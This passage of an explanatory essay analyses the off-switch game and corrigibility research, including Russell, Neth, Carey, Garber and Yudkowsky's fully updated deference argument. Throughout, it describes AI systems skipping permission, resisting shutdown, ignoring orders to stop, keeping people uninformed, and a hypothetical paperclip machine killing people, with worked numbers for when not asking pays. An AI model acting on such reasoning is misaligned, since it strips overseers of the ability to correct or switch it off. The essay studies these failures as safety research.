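2. For each of these orders, it calculates whether it would have chosen the same action if it had estimated the weights from that order alone.
3. If the answer is almost always yes, it starts acting on its own estimates. Otherwise it goes on obeying.

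The test works in the simulation because ten weights are enough to give ten random options any values. With the right features, some set of weights can therefore explain any single order, so orders that no weights can explain are a sign that features are missing. The robot with this test earned more than the one without it when features were missing, and did equally well when none were.

The test can fail to detect a missing feature, as the hotel example shows. If Harriet had only two hotels to choose from, price alone could explain any order, since she would always be picking the cheaper or the more expensive one. Robbie would pass the test without knowing that she cares about quiet. The test also doesn't check for faulty assumptions about how people make mistakes. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people aren't noisily rational, but the simulated people they used were.

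### The case for obedience

Blind obedience doesn't depend on the robot's model of the person, so it avoids all these errors. If a robot always booked the hotel Harriet ordered, the result would be no worse than her own choice, however badly the robot misunderstood her.

Obedience is also simple to check. An inspector can compare a robot's orders with what it did. If the robot instead infers what Harriet wants, a mismatch could mean that it corrected her mistake or that it misunderstood her, and the inspector can't tell which without knowing her preferences. This matters if governments are to regulate such machines. In *If We Succeed*, Russell mentions the software standards for phone apps, which a computer can check automatically, as a small-scale precedent for AI standards. Checking that a robot followed its orders is much closer to this kind of automatic check than checking that it judged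 people's preferences correctly.

Milli and colleagues concede much of this case. They conclude that robots should eventually decide when to follow orders, but that until then designers must make robots err on the side of obedience. Their own robot also falls back on obeying when its model fails the test. But they reject obedience as a permanent rule because a robot that always obeys can do no better than the person's decisions. They don't explain how to tell when robots can stop erring on the side of obedience. Ten orders were enough in a simulation with ten features, but that result doesn't show how many a household robot would need.

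Both advantages of obedience depend on the kind of order the person gives. In the model of Milli and colleagues, an order specifies exactly one action, so the robot doesn't have to interpret it and anyone can see whether it complied. "Fetch me a coffee" specifies a result that many actions could produce. An inspector would have to decide whether a ten-day walk through the desert counts as compliance. To carry out such an order sensibly, the robot needs a model of what Harriet wants, so it can make the same kinds of mistake as the inferring robot. "Stop" needs far less interpretation, which is one reason to consider giving shutdown orders priority over everything else.

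## When people make mistakes or know less than the machine

An order to stop is easy to interpret, but it can still be a mistake. The proof that an uncertain robot gains by letting Harriet switch it off assumes that asking her has no drawbacks and that she judges every proposal correctly. The second assumption requires her to know every relevant fact that the robot knows. If either assumption is false, a robot whose only goal is to satisfy her preferences may calculate that she is better off if it doesn't ask.

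### A toddler in a self-driving car

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and think it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child an off switch. The car has little uncertainty about its task of driving safely to school. If something were wrong with its driving, a toddler could hardly tell what, let alone respond sensibly. They add that the argument doesn't apply to an adult with a physical disability, because the problem is the toddler's limited reasoning.

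Their Theorem 2 gives the condition under which a robot should still ask somebody who makes mistakes. It assumes that the robot's belief about U, the action's value to the person, follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let π(U) be the probability that she lets an action worth U go ahead, and π′(U) its slope, which is how fast that probability rises as the action gets better. Let C stand for a correction, in which she decides the opposite of what the robot would have done alone. The incentive to ask is then

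Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

The first term is what the robot gains because her corrections depend on U. The second is what it would expect to lose if corrections came at random, like the lightning in the hotel example. The robot should check whether the first term is larger.

The proof uses a standard fact about bell curves:

E[U × π(U)] = μ × E[π(U)] + σ² × E[π′(U)]

The left side is the value of asking, since U counts only when she approves. If μ is positive, the robot would have acted without asking, with an expected value of μ. Subtracting μ from the right side leaves σ² × E[π′(U)] − μ × (1 − E[π(U)]), where 1 − E[π(U)] is the probability that she switches the robot off. The negative case works the same way, except that the robot would have switched itself off without asking.

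Suppose Robbie's belief about a hotel has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30. Harriet approves if the hotel seems worth more than zero to her, but her impression includes a random error, which also follows a bell curve:

| Standard deviation of Harriet's error | First term | Second term | Incentive to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.3 | 3.7 | 7.6 |
| 40 | 7.0 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 3.4 | 4.6 | −1.2 |

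Larger errors make her refuse slightly more often, from 37 percent of the time in the first row to 46 percent in the last. More importantly, her refusals depend less on whether the hotel is bad, so the first term falls by more than two-thirds. In the last row, Robbie should book without asking.

In the toddler's case the first term is tiny, because the car is nearly certain what to do and a toddler presses buttons regardless of how well the car is driving. If μ is zero, the robot has no preference between acting and switching itself off, so it loses nothing by asking anyone whose approvals depend even slightly on U. If the average slope is negative, meaning the person tends to approve worse actions more often than better ones, the robot should never ask.

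### How often a person can be wrong

Bell curves are convenient but often unrealistic. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops that assumption. A person choosing between two options picks either the better or the worse one, so the paper models someone who makes mistakes as a perfectly rational person who shares the robot's payoff with some probability and otherwise wants the exact opposite.

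Their result needs only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and how often the person decides correctly in each case. It can be written with G and L, the probability-weighted gain and loss from the proof of Theorem 1. If e₁ is the chance that she refuses a good action and e₂ the chance that she approves a bad one, proposing and waiting is worth

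(1 − e₁) × G − e₂ × L

If the action has positive expected utility, the robot would otherwise act and expect G − L, so waiting is better when (1 − e₂) × L is greater than e₁ × G. If both kinds of mistake have the same probability e, this becomes (1 − e) × L > e × G, or

e < L / (G + L)

For an action with negative expected utility, the alternative is to switch off, and the threshold becomes G / (G + L).

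In Russell's hotel example, the value lies between −40 and 60, so G is 18 and L is 8. Robbie should ask as long as Harriet's answer is wrong less than 31 percent of the time. The threshold is much lower in Neth's example, where Robbie puts the value between −10 and 90. There G is 40.5 and L is 0.5, so the threshold is 0.5/41, or about 1.2 percent. If Harriet's answer is more likely than that to be wrong, Robbie does better to book without asking.

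Neth thinks such mistakes are common. Robbie might mishear "yes" as "no", which better microphones could fix. But Harriet might also lie, deceive herself about what she wants, or mislead Robbie for strategic reasons. Designers could try to make Robbie ignore these possibilities, but Neth points out that a robot with such a poor grasp of psychology would do badly at many real tasks, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy.

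If Harriet gives the wrong answer 2 percent of the time, asking her and obeying the answer is worth 39.7 to Robbie, while booking without asking is worth 40. If Robbie heard her refuse but could still choose, it would put the chance that she didn't want the hotel at 84 percent. It would book anyway, because a bad booking loses her only 5 on average and a good one gains her 45. So asking is worse than booking outright only if Robbie has to obey her answer.

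The threshold assumes that mistakes are equally likely whatever is at stake. This assumption is more realistic for mishearing a word than for misjudging a hotel. Suppose Harriet is noisily rational with β = 2, so that nearly all her mistakes concern hotels she hardly cares about either way. She then decides wrongly about 2.8 percent of the time, which is more than twice Neth's threshold. Yet Robbie still gains 0.44 by asking, close to the 0.5 it would gain if she were never wrong. Wängberg and colleagues' formula wrongly favors booking without asking in this case because it multiplies average error rates by average stakes, although they present it as valid for any pattern of errors.

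Higher stakes can also make asking more attractive. Neth adapts an example of Russell's in which a robot is confident in a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange, and goes ahead without asking. Suppose the robot thinks the plan has a 99 percent chance of being worth 50 and a 1 percent chance of being worth −3,000. G is then 49.5 and L is 30, so the robot should ask anyone who is wrong less than 38 percent of the time. It would skip asking such a person only if it had badly underestimated how much people might mind an orange sky or how likely they were to mind. That could easily happen, but the problem would then be the robot's prior more than people's unreliable answers.

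### Robots that would rather not listen

Neth argues separately that some rational robots would avoid even free information that left their options open, because these robots don't meet the conditions of Good's theorem.

Some decision theories allow an agent to pay extra attention to bad outcomes. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, the agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of its probability instead of the probability itself. Suppose a cautious Robbie squares the probabilities. To simplify Neth's hotel, say that it is worth 45 to Harriet with a probability of 90 percent and −5 otherwise, and that her answers mislead 2 percent of the time. Robbie's options are then worth:

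- book without listening: −5 + 0.9² × 50 = 35.5
- listen, then decide: −5 + 0.998² × 5 + 0.882² × 45 ≈ 35.0

If Robbie listens, it books after a "yes" and drops the plan after a "no". The result then has a 99.8 percent chance of being at least 0 and an 88.2 percent chance of being 45. The second figure is lower than 90 percent because a misleading "no" sometimes makes Robbie drop a hotel Harriet would have liked. Squaring makes this loss count for more, so the cautious robot prefers not to hear her answer.

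Robots that don't assign exact probabilities can avoid information for similar reasons, and so can a robot that maximizes expected utility but assigns some probability to updating wrongly. Neth considers it reasonable to allow for such errors, since any physical mechanism can fail and exact updating is *NP-hard*, meaning no known method is fast on every large problem. Good approximations don't restore the guarantee, because any chance of updating wrongly makes refusing information best in some situation. The argument doesn't show that such situations are common.

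A referee suggested that designers could avoid unusual decision theories. Neth agrees that this is reasonable but considers it a drawback, because many people are averse to risk and might want a machine that shares their caution.

Neth concludes that attempts to prove machines beneficial face a dilemma. Strong assumptions, such as perfect updating and perfect access to people's preferences, make it possible to prove that a robot will always defer, but real machines may not satisfy them. Weaker assumptions apply to more machines, but little can be proved from them. This is a good objection to claims of a guarantee, though it is less informative about how often robots would fail to ask. Neth accepts that they might ask nearly always, but replies that a single failure could be irreversible and that nobody has given good reason to think failures will be extremely rare.

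### When the machine knows something the person doesn't

A person who never makes a mistake can still lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, assumes that the person is perfectly rational and that the machine can ask her questions without penalty, but gives the two of them different information. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) calls this model the most general variant of the off-switch game.

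In their File Deletion Game, a woman asks an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained some code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

| | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
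|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| She has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code on the newer one merely fails to delete the files.

If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from being asked. With version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. With version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she approves. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

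The two can do better if the assistant runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code. She then knows that any code it asks about is modern, so she approves it on version 2.0 and refuses it on version 1.0. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and no other pair of strategies does as well. The assistant sometimes runs code she would have stopped, but asking selectively is its only way to tell her that the code is modern.

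If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she would decide correctly in all four cases, for an expected payoff of 2, and the assistant could ask every time. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that always asking is an optimal strategy for the machine if the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows. They also prove that never asking is optimal if the machine knows everything relevant that the person knows.

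It would be natural to expect that a machine will ask more often as the person learns more. A variant of the game shows that it may ask less. There are now three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the woman sees only the first digit of her version number. She can't tell 1.0 from 1.1, and across the two, running the code is worse on average than not running it, so she approves only on version 2.0. The assistant's best strategy is to ask every time, which gives a payoff of 1.

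Now suppose she sees the whole number. If the assistant still asked every time, she would approve on 1.1 and 2.0, for a payoff of 7/6. But approving on 1.1 is a mistake when the code is type A. The assistant can raise the payoff to 4/3 by running type A without asking, which is worth a little on average, and asking only about type B, where she can now block the one disastrous case. Her better information makes her more useful on type B, and the assistant takes advantage of it by no longer asking her about type A.

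A machine can also ask less often when it knows less. In another example, an assistant offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code, but its repairs sometimes introduce new ones. The programmer is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and the code may have few, some or many bugs. A novice always gains from the repairs, while an expert gains only if there are many bugs. An assistant that can distinguish all three levels fixes the bugs without asking only when there are many, for a payoff of 11/6. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it fixes them without asking in both cases, and the payoff falls to 5/3. Asking in both cases would lower the payoff further, because an expert who couldn't tell how many bugs there were would refuse.

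Better communication doesn't always help either, unless the machine can tell the person everything it observes. Garber and colleagues construct games in which the machine goes from always asking to hardly ever asking when it is given one more possible message to send. They also consider a perhaps more realistic case, in which the person infers nothing from the machine's asking. In some of these games, better information leaves her worse off, so the machine could have an incentive to keep her ignorant.

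The researchers built these small games to prove that such effects are possible. The games don't show whether similar cases are common in practice, but the results count against any simple rule that a machine will defer more when people know more or the machine knows less.

### The cost of asking

Questions take time, and Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, describe how bad this could get. A household robot might ask whether to switch itself off before picking up a mug, again before rinsing a plate, and again before touching a couch cushion. It would probably never do anything its owner disliked, but it would also be practically useless. If each question costs c and each answer is wrong with probability e, the robot should ask about an action that looks good on average only if

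(1 − e) × L − e × G > c

A designer can't easily reduce both e and c. People judge a small step more reliably than a long plan, so breaking plans into steps reduces mistakes but requires more questions. A commenter on the post doubts that small steps are always safe to judge, since someone who approved an internet message one bit at a time would have no idea what it did.

Freedman and Gleave also let the game last 100 rounds. Suppose one action is worth −1 per round and another is worth 1. The robot proposes the bad one, and the person tells it to switch off. In a one-round game, the robot would comply. With 99 rounds left, it does better to stay on, do nothing this round, and propose the other action in the next. Giving the person a third answer, "wait", solves this problem. If she says "off" when she could have said "wait", the robot can infer that it has nothing worthwhile left to propose.

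They find the way their robots fail somewhat reassuring. A robot that ignores an order to switch off typically pauses or looks for more information, and is unlikely to carry out the action Harriet has just vetoed. This is less reassuring when her answer may be mistaken, since Neth's robot would book the hotel whether or not she objected.

### Whether not asking serves the person

In all these models, the machine doesn't ask only when it calculates that not asking will leave the person better off. The toddler gets to school, and the woman gets more of her files deleted on average. Since Russell's first principle is that machines should serve people's preferences, a defender can say that a robot that sometimes doesn't ask is doing what it should.

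Neth accepts that Robbie acts rationally given its prior. But the result is acceptable to Harriet only if the prior is reasonable, and he thinks specifying the right prior would be about as hard for a designer as writing down the right objective, which the proposal was supposed to make unnecessary. Robbie defers to Harriet under almost any prior if she never errs, but if her answers can mislead it, whether it defers depends on the details of the prior.

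In the two hotel examples, Robbie can do more harm by failing to ask than by asking unnecessarily. Suppose Harriet's answers mislead 2 percent of the time and Robbie believes that the hotel's value lies between −10 and 90. Robbie then expects booking without asking to be worth 0.3 more than asking. If the value really lies between −40 and 60, booking outright is worth 10 and asking is worth 17.5, so Harriet is 7.5 worse off when Robbie doesn't ask. A designer who thought there was even a 5 percent chance of such an error should make Robbie ask.

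Robbie could do this calculation itself if its prior included the possibility that the lower range was right. That would protect Harriet only from errors that someone had anticipated. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) presents games in which a programming error sometimes gives the robot the wrong reward function. In one, the robot ignores a recommendation to shut down in 5 percent of cases, which reduces the payoff by 50 each time. This lowers the average payoff by 2.5, enough to make it negative whatever the person does. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), a later review of the field, notes that an inaccurate prior undermines people's ability to correct important errors by giving instructions.

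A person may be unable to correct the robot even if she makes no mistakes and knows exactly what she wants. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot take turns placing blocks. Two blocks are in place, and the shape she wants needs the next one at the side. The only other shape the robot considers needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot assumes that she places blocks as if she were building alone, so it expects someone who wanted the other shape to choose the side half the time. When she places a block there, the odds in favor of her shape therefore only double. If the robot began more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, it still considers that shape more likely and completes it. Placing her block on top instead would also help the robot complete the wrong shape.

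The robot's mistake is to assume that she ignores its presence. If it instead expects her to choose moves that show what she wants, it treats the block at the side as a deliberate signal, and she can get the shape she wants whatever the robot believed at first. Lazarski and Fisac prove this for tasks where one well-chosen move can distinguish all the possible goals.

Even a model that predicts a person's choices well may leave out some of what she cares about. Garber and colleagues warn that the payoff in their game may capture only what a person acts to maximize, which may not be all of her preferences. Harriet might want Robbie to consult her about her own travel even when it would choose the same hotel without asking. Russell's definition of preferences includes that wish, but Robbie will give it weight only if its model allows that she might have it.

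## Does deference fade as the machine becomes confident?

Every time Harriet approves or rejects a hotel, Robbie learns something about her and becomes less uncertain. Robbie asks because it is uncertain, so it seems that a robot that learns well will eventually stop asking.

As Robbie becomes more confident, the incentive to ask Harriet can shrink to zero, but it can become negative only if she sometimes makes mistakes. A negative incentive means that Robbie expects a better result from acting without asking.

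### Narrowing the range around the same best guess

Suppose Robbie always expects the hotel to be worth 10 to Harriet but becomes surer of this over time. Russell's range of −40 to 60 narrows in steps until it runs from 0 to 20. The figures below are an illustration worked out from the formulas for G, L and the error threshold, and don't come from any of the papers:

| Robbie's range | Incentive if Harriet is never wrong | Incentive if she is wrong 5% of the time | Error rate at which Robbie stops asking |
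|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 8 | 6.7 | 31% |
| −10 to 30 | 1.25 | 0.6 | 10% |
| −2 to 22 | 0.08 | −0.4 | 0.8% |
| 0 to 20 | 0 | −0.5 | 0% |

In the top row, Robbie should ask Harriet even if she is wrong almost a third of the time. In the third row, Robbie should not ask if she is wrong even once in a hundred times. Robbie's best guess and Harriet's judgment are the same in both rows, but in the third there are fewer bad hotels for her to stop, and a mistaken refusal still loses her a good one.

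Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot a robot's incentive to defer when its belief about an action's value follows a bell curve and the person never errs. The incentive falls to zero as the curve narrows, and it also falls as the expected value moves away from zero in either direction. Robbie could therefore lose most of its reason to ask if its estimate of the hotel's value rose, even if it became no more certain of that estimate.

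Their Corollary 1 covers the extreme case, in which the robot assigns all its probability to a single value of U. Waiting is then optimal only if the person decides correctly. If π is the probability that she lets the action go ahead, the incentive to wait is:

- −U × (1 − π) if U is positive
- U × π if U is negative

(The paper prints these two cases the wrong way round.) Neither expression can be above zero, and each reaches zero only if Harriet makes the right choice every time. A noisily rational Harriet with β = 2 would refuse a hotel worth exactly 10 to her about 0.7 percent of the time, so a Robbie that knew the value would lose only 0.07 on average by asking, but would gain nothing in return. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't find this surprising, because a robot that already knows what it is supposed to do should take steps to prevent a person's mistakes.

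*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) reaches similar conclusions with a signaling game, in which one player has private information and sends messages about it to the other. Here the messages are the person's preferences. The robot is always willing to defer to a fully rational person. It stays under the supervision of a person with limited rationality only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about her utility. Uncertainty alone isn't sufficient, since in the third row of the table Robbie is still uncertain but wouldn't ask a Harriet who is wrong 5 percent of the time.

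The robot's deference depends on how confident it is, regardless of whether it is right. Suppose Robbie wrongly concludes that the hotel is worth between 0 and 20 to Harriet, when its true value to her is −30. Robbie books it and treats her objection as a mistake. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore requires the machine's uncertainty to be *calibrated*, meaning no surer than its evidence justifies, and notes that the result weakens if the machine is overconfident.

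### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks confidence will undermine deference in any sufficiently capable machine. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference. A machine that has learned all it can from people has no further reason to defer to them, and if it can predict this, it may not defer to them even while it is still learning.

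Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, starts with the best case for Russell's approach. A machine thinks one of three utility functions is right and gives each a probability of one third. When it begins to act on the first, its programmers head for the off switch. The machine takes this as evidence that the first function is wrong, which leaves the other two at 50 percent each.

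Some invented numbers show why it might now accept shutdown. Say that the best achievable outcome scores 100 under whichever function is right and 0 under the other:

- If the machine guesses, it scores 50 on average.
- If it settles for a compromise between the two functions, it scores 40 under either.
- If it shuts down, people pursue what they really want, though less skillfully than a machine could, and score 60.

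So the machine should let people switch it off, even though it estimates that it is more capable than they are. The case for shutdown gets stronger as the number of candidates grows. With a thousand candidates, a random guess would be right one time in a thousand, and people would need very little skill to do better.

But the machine has another option. It can avoid shutdown, find out which function is right, and then act on it. If that scores 95, allowing for the cost of finding out, it beats everything on the list. The full argument runs as follows:

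1. The machine is uncertain between goals that call for very different outcomes. Otherwise it could choose an outcome that is good under all of them and wouldn't need people at all.
2. It believes that people's behavior reflects the right goal. Otherwise it would have no reason to leave matters to them.
3. It can therefore discover the right goal by watching people or questioning them. For this it needs their information, but it doesn't need their permission.
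4. Once it knows the goal, it can achieve it better than they can.
5. So it does best to stay on, learn, and then act.
6. It can work this out before it has learned anything, so it has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.
7. The goal it ends up with is badly wrong.

Step 3 uses Russell's own premise against him. The machine defers to people because their behavior carries information about what they want, but that information also lets it stop relying on them. Arbital considers blocking this step by making the machine believe that it can't learn from what people do. That would break step 2 and remove the machine's reason to defer. If no observation of any kind could show what people want, the machine would average over the remaining possibilities and pursue that average as a fixed objective, like the host who could learn nothing more about her guest.

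Step 6 requires only that the machine know it will reach a conclusion and act on it, not what that conclusion will be. The online supplements to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, repeat the point. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reproduces their warning about a machine that works out where its learning will lead and then ignores the people waving frantically to say that they made a mistake in setting it up. The machine would also resist a change to its prior, since a different prior would lead it to a different goal.

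Without step 7, the other six would be good news, because the machine would insist on doing what people really want. Arbital defends this step by saying that every prior anyone knows how to write down seems likely to lead very far from human values. This is a judgment about the state of research, and the argument can't prove it.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives a shorter version. A machine intends to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color, which it thinks is blue. People try to switch it off. They argue that if it lets them, they will fill the universe with good things, many of which will be the right color. The machine asks what their favorite color is, and they say red. It kills them all and makes red paperclips. The people were right that they knew something the machine wanted to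 know, but they could tell it in one word, and it was never uncertain about making paperclips.

Step 5 resembles a possibility that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raised, in which a robot might disable its off switch to consult other sources. Harriet's mistakes give Robbie more reason to do this. If Robbie's range is −40 to 60 and she is wrong 5 percent of the time, asking her is worth 16.7, compared with 18 for working out the exact value from her old travel reviews. Robbie then prefers the reviews, and it also prefers that she not switch it off by mistake while it reads them.

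### Asking permission to keep learning

Russell answered Yudkowsky in an exchange that Alexander published with his essay. He argued in one reply that "do nothing and keep observing" is itself an action, so the theorem about the off-switch game applies to it too. If a robot is unsure whether people would allow it to stay on, because it may be using scarce resources or blocking the train tracks, it should ask. Russell doesn't see the problem if staying on is guaranteed to be harmless.

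However, the machine in Yudkowsky's argument plans to observe and then act on what it learns, so U has to stand for the value of the whole plan. Suppose the machine believes that it will learn what Harriet really wants, and that it will do nothing if nothing is worth doing. Then, apart from any loss from staying on, it sees no way for the plan to leave her worse off than shutdown would. L, the harm that her refusal would prevent, is therefore zero. The machine gains nothing by asking her, and it loses something if there is any chance that she will refuse by mistake.

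Russell's reply therefore works only for a machine that suspects its own learning may go wrong. It doesn't work for an ordinary Bayesian machine, which acts on its posterior and so trusts its learning completely.

Arbital's entry considers how to build in that suspicion. The machine would have to believe that, even after weighing all the evidence, it would do worse than people left to themselves. But any particular sign of this, such as programmers rushing to switch it off, is just more evidence, so the machine updates on it and then trusts its updated opinion.

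The entry compares this to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in decision theory. A man must either stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who predicts people extremely well, has told him that whichever he chooses will be the wrong one. Some unusual decision theories can represent his situation. Arbital suggests that a machine might represent its own unreliability in a similar way, but offers this only as a direction for research.

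### Errors that no evidence can correct

Ryan Carey's example in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* shows how a machine can be uncertain, update correctly, and still be impossible to correct. The machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 if a parameter θ is 0, or −50 if θ is 1. Both values of θ are equally likely, and only the person knows which is true. If the person orders the safe action, a machine without errors concludes that θ is almost certainly 1 and obeys.

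Now suppose a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so the machine believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. The machine is still uncertain about θ and still learns about it from her orders. But the risky action is now better for either value of θ, so nothing she tells the machine will change its choice. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because shutdown is worth 0 and the machine expects at least 2 from the risky action.

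Carey adds that, with a trivial change to the example, a wrong prior would cause the same trouble. Suppose the formula is correct, but the designer has given θ = 1 a probability of zero. The machine then values the risky action at 2 and the safe one at 1. It treats her order to play safe as a slip, and she loses 50. Even if she repeats the order a thousand times, it infers that each one is a slip.

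A tiny probability would have been enough to prevent this. Say that the designer gave θ = 1 a probability of one in a million. Carey's machines assume that people occasionally choose at random. If they do so 1 percent of the time, a person with two options picks the wrong one about once in 200 choices, so each order to play safe multiplies the odds that θ is 1 by 199. The machine gives up the risky action once that probability exceeds 1/52, or about 1.9 percent. One order raises it to about 0.02 percent, a second raises it to 3.8 percent, and the machine complies. (This assumes that it treats the two orders as independent. If it thought she might repeat the same slip, the second order would count for less.)

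So for this kind of error, it matters a great deal whether the truth starts with a little probability or none. Russell makes the same objection to the paperclip story. In his view, a machine could become certain of such a terrible goal only if its designers had given it a prior that assigned zero probability to everything except people wanting the universe filled with paperclips in one of three colors. He thinks this case has little to do with the off switch, except to repeat that a machine with a fixed objective has an incentive to avoid being switched off.

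But the sign error shows that a good prior over preferences isn't enough, because other parts of the machine can be wrong. Milli and colleagues proposed testing a robot's model with a trial period of obedience, and Carey describes a faulty machine that would pass. It mistakenly treats two different actions, one good and one bad, as the same. During the trial, the person always chooses the good one. Because the machine can't tell the two apart, it predicts her choices perfectly and passes. From then on it always performs the bad one. If the good action was shutting down, it will ignore every future instruction to do so.

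*Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*, a review of Russell's book, objects more generally that a design based on uncertainty requires its builders to get one component after another "right enough". Carey concludes that the theorems about the off-switch game "are no substitute for a working shutdown button", because people need the button most when something else in the machine has gone wrong.

### The machine that has learned correctly

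A defender of Russell can reply that a machine that thinks shutdown would be bad for people is probably right, provided its prior included their real preferences and it has learned from good evidence. If it is right, switching it off would be a mistake. Robbie is right in the same way, on a smaller scale, to bring Harriet coffee after she absentmindedly orders tea. A more capable machine should also make fewer mistakes, and so should wrongly resist shutdown less often.

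This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks resistance is bad in itself. Yudkowsky doesn't deny that a machine that had learned the right goal would be good to have. But people want an off switch in case the machine has learned the wrong goal, and greater capability helps only with errors the machine can recognize. Carey's machine with the plus sign could become far more intelligent without ever discovering that its formula was wrong, because it judges everything else by that formula.

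Russell also argues that the machine's final model of what people want needn't be perfect. Suppose the prior rules out people's real utility function but allows one close enough that a machine maximizing it would give them at least 99.9 percent of what they could have had. They would still be much better off than if they had relied on their own efforts.

That is true, but Russell measures the error by how much people lose from it, so a small error is harmless by definition. A designer needs to know whether a small error in the model leads to a small loss, and that depends on what the model omits. If Harriet's well-being is the sum of a hundred equally important things and the machine leaves out one, she may lose about 1 percent. If the missing item is food, she starves, like Midas. Alexander writes that the machine would resist shutdown even if its goal were 0.1 percent off. He is right,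 but this is alarming only if the error is of the second kind. Yudkowsky expects that kind. He says that any rule people currently know how to state will settle on values so far from human ones that maximizing them would destroy everything of value. Neither Alexander nor Yudkowsky offers a way to test which kind of error a machine would have.

Russell also objects to Alexander's claim that the proposal merely moves the problem up a level because designers still have to write down the rules for inferring preferences and get them right the first time. He compares it with finding the square root of a trillion-digit number. Nobody can do that in their head, but a person can write down a method and prove it correct, which is real progress.

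Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. But the comparison with square roots leaves out that anyone can check a square root by multiplying it by itself, while nobody has a comparable way to check a machine's conclusions about what people want.

Even if a machine is uncertain about people's preferences, its designers therefore still need to find a learning method that leads it to the right ones. With such a method, they would have much less need for an off switch. Yudkowsky says a machine built with a perfect rule still wouldn't let people shut it down, although they would have no reason to want to. If the designers had left out a line of code, the machine wouldn't let them add it.

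Someone could accept all this and still value uncertainty as temporary protection. A machine with much left to learn has more reason to listen, and meanwhile researchers can improve its model of how people think and make mistakes. They might even improve it as fast as machines become more capable, so that the machine's best guess about people's preferences is always good enough to act on.

Step 6 of Yudkowsky's argument addresses this hope, but it applies only to a machine that expects to succeed if it resists. In the example with invented numbers, shutdown was worth 60 and staying on to learn was worth 95. Suppose a failed attempt to resist would end in shutdown anyway and do enough damage to lower the score to 30. Resisting is then worthwhile only if it succeeds more than about 46 percent of the time. A household robot that people can easily unplug would succeed far less often, so its uncertainty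 does make it safer. That may not be true of the machines Russell mainly worries about, which are more intelligent than people.

### Preferences that change or stay hidden

The machine may never finish learning, because Harriet's tastes change as she gets older. If they change fast enough, Robbie will always have something to ask her. Suppose that after years of bookings Robbie has narrowed its range for a certain kind of hotel to between 0 and 20, and Harriet then stops traveling for a while. If Robbie's model allows for changes of taste, the range might widen to between −10 and 30 before her next trip. Robbie's incentive to ask then rises from 0 to 1.25, and it can again tolerate an error rate of up to 10 percent in her answers.

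So changes in preferences can restore deference if the designer's model allows for them. The assistance game as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined it doesn't, because θ stays the same throughout. Such changes also don't remove step 3 of Yudkowsky's argument, since Robbie can track Harriet's new tastes by watching her. Robbie may even have an additional reason to stay on, because it can't follow those changes while switched off.

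A stronger reply seems to be that people's preferences can never be fully identified. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the same behavior fits many different rewards, so a machine that updates correctly may never become certain of any of them. Yudkowsky answers that even without certainty, a machine stops exploring and starts acting when it no longer expects to find evidence that would settle its remaining doubts.

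Suppose, for example, that Robbie can't tell whether Harriet likes quiet hotels, or dislikes them but always chooses against her own taste. Both explanations predict that she will make the same bookings and press the off switch on the same occasions, so when she presses it, Robbie's probabilities for the two explanations don't change. Robbie's uncertainty between them therefore gives it no reason to let her decide.

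Deference lasts if the machine has uncertainty that the person can resolve and that it can't resolve more easily in some other way. There may always be some uncertainty of this kind. Harriet knows how she feels this morning, and she may have heard about the builders outside the hotel. This gives Robbie a reason to consult her about a particular matter, but not necessarily to let her switch it off for good, especially if it could get the answer by listening to her and staying on.

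### How broad a prior can be

Designers can try to avoid a prior that excludes the truth by not ruling out any possibility. Russell says the machine should begin with a weak prior, one that favors no possibility strongly, and converge gradually. Until then, it will act cautiously, ask permission, and keep observing. In principle, a designer could give some probability to every utility function that a computer program can calculate. The paperclip machine's prior would then include the possibility that people don't want paperclips.

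Carey's objection is practical. To be safe in this way, a machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could possibly matter, and no computer can do Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values. Designers would have to use shortcuts that drop or lump together some of the possibilities, and they would need to be sure that none of those will ever matter.

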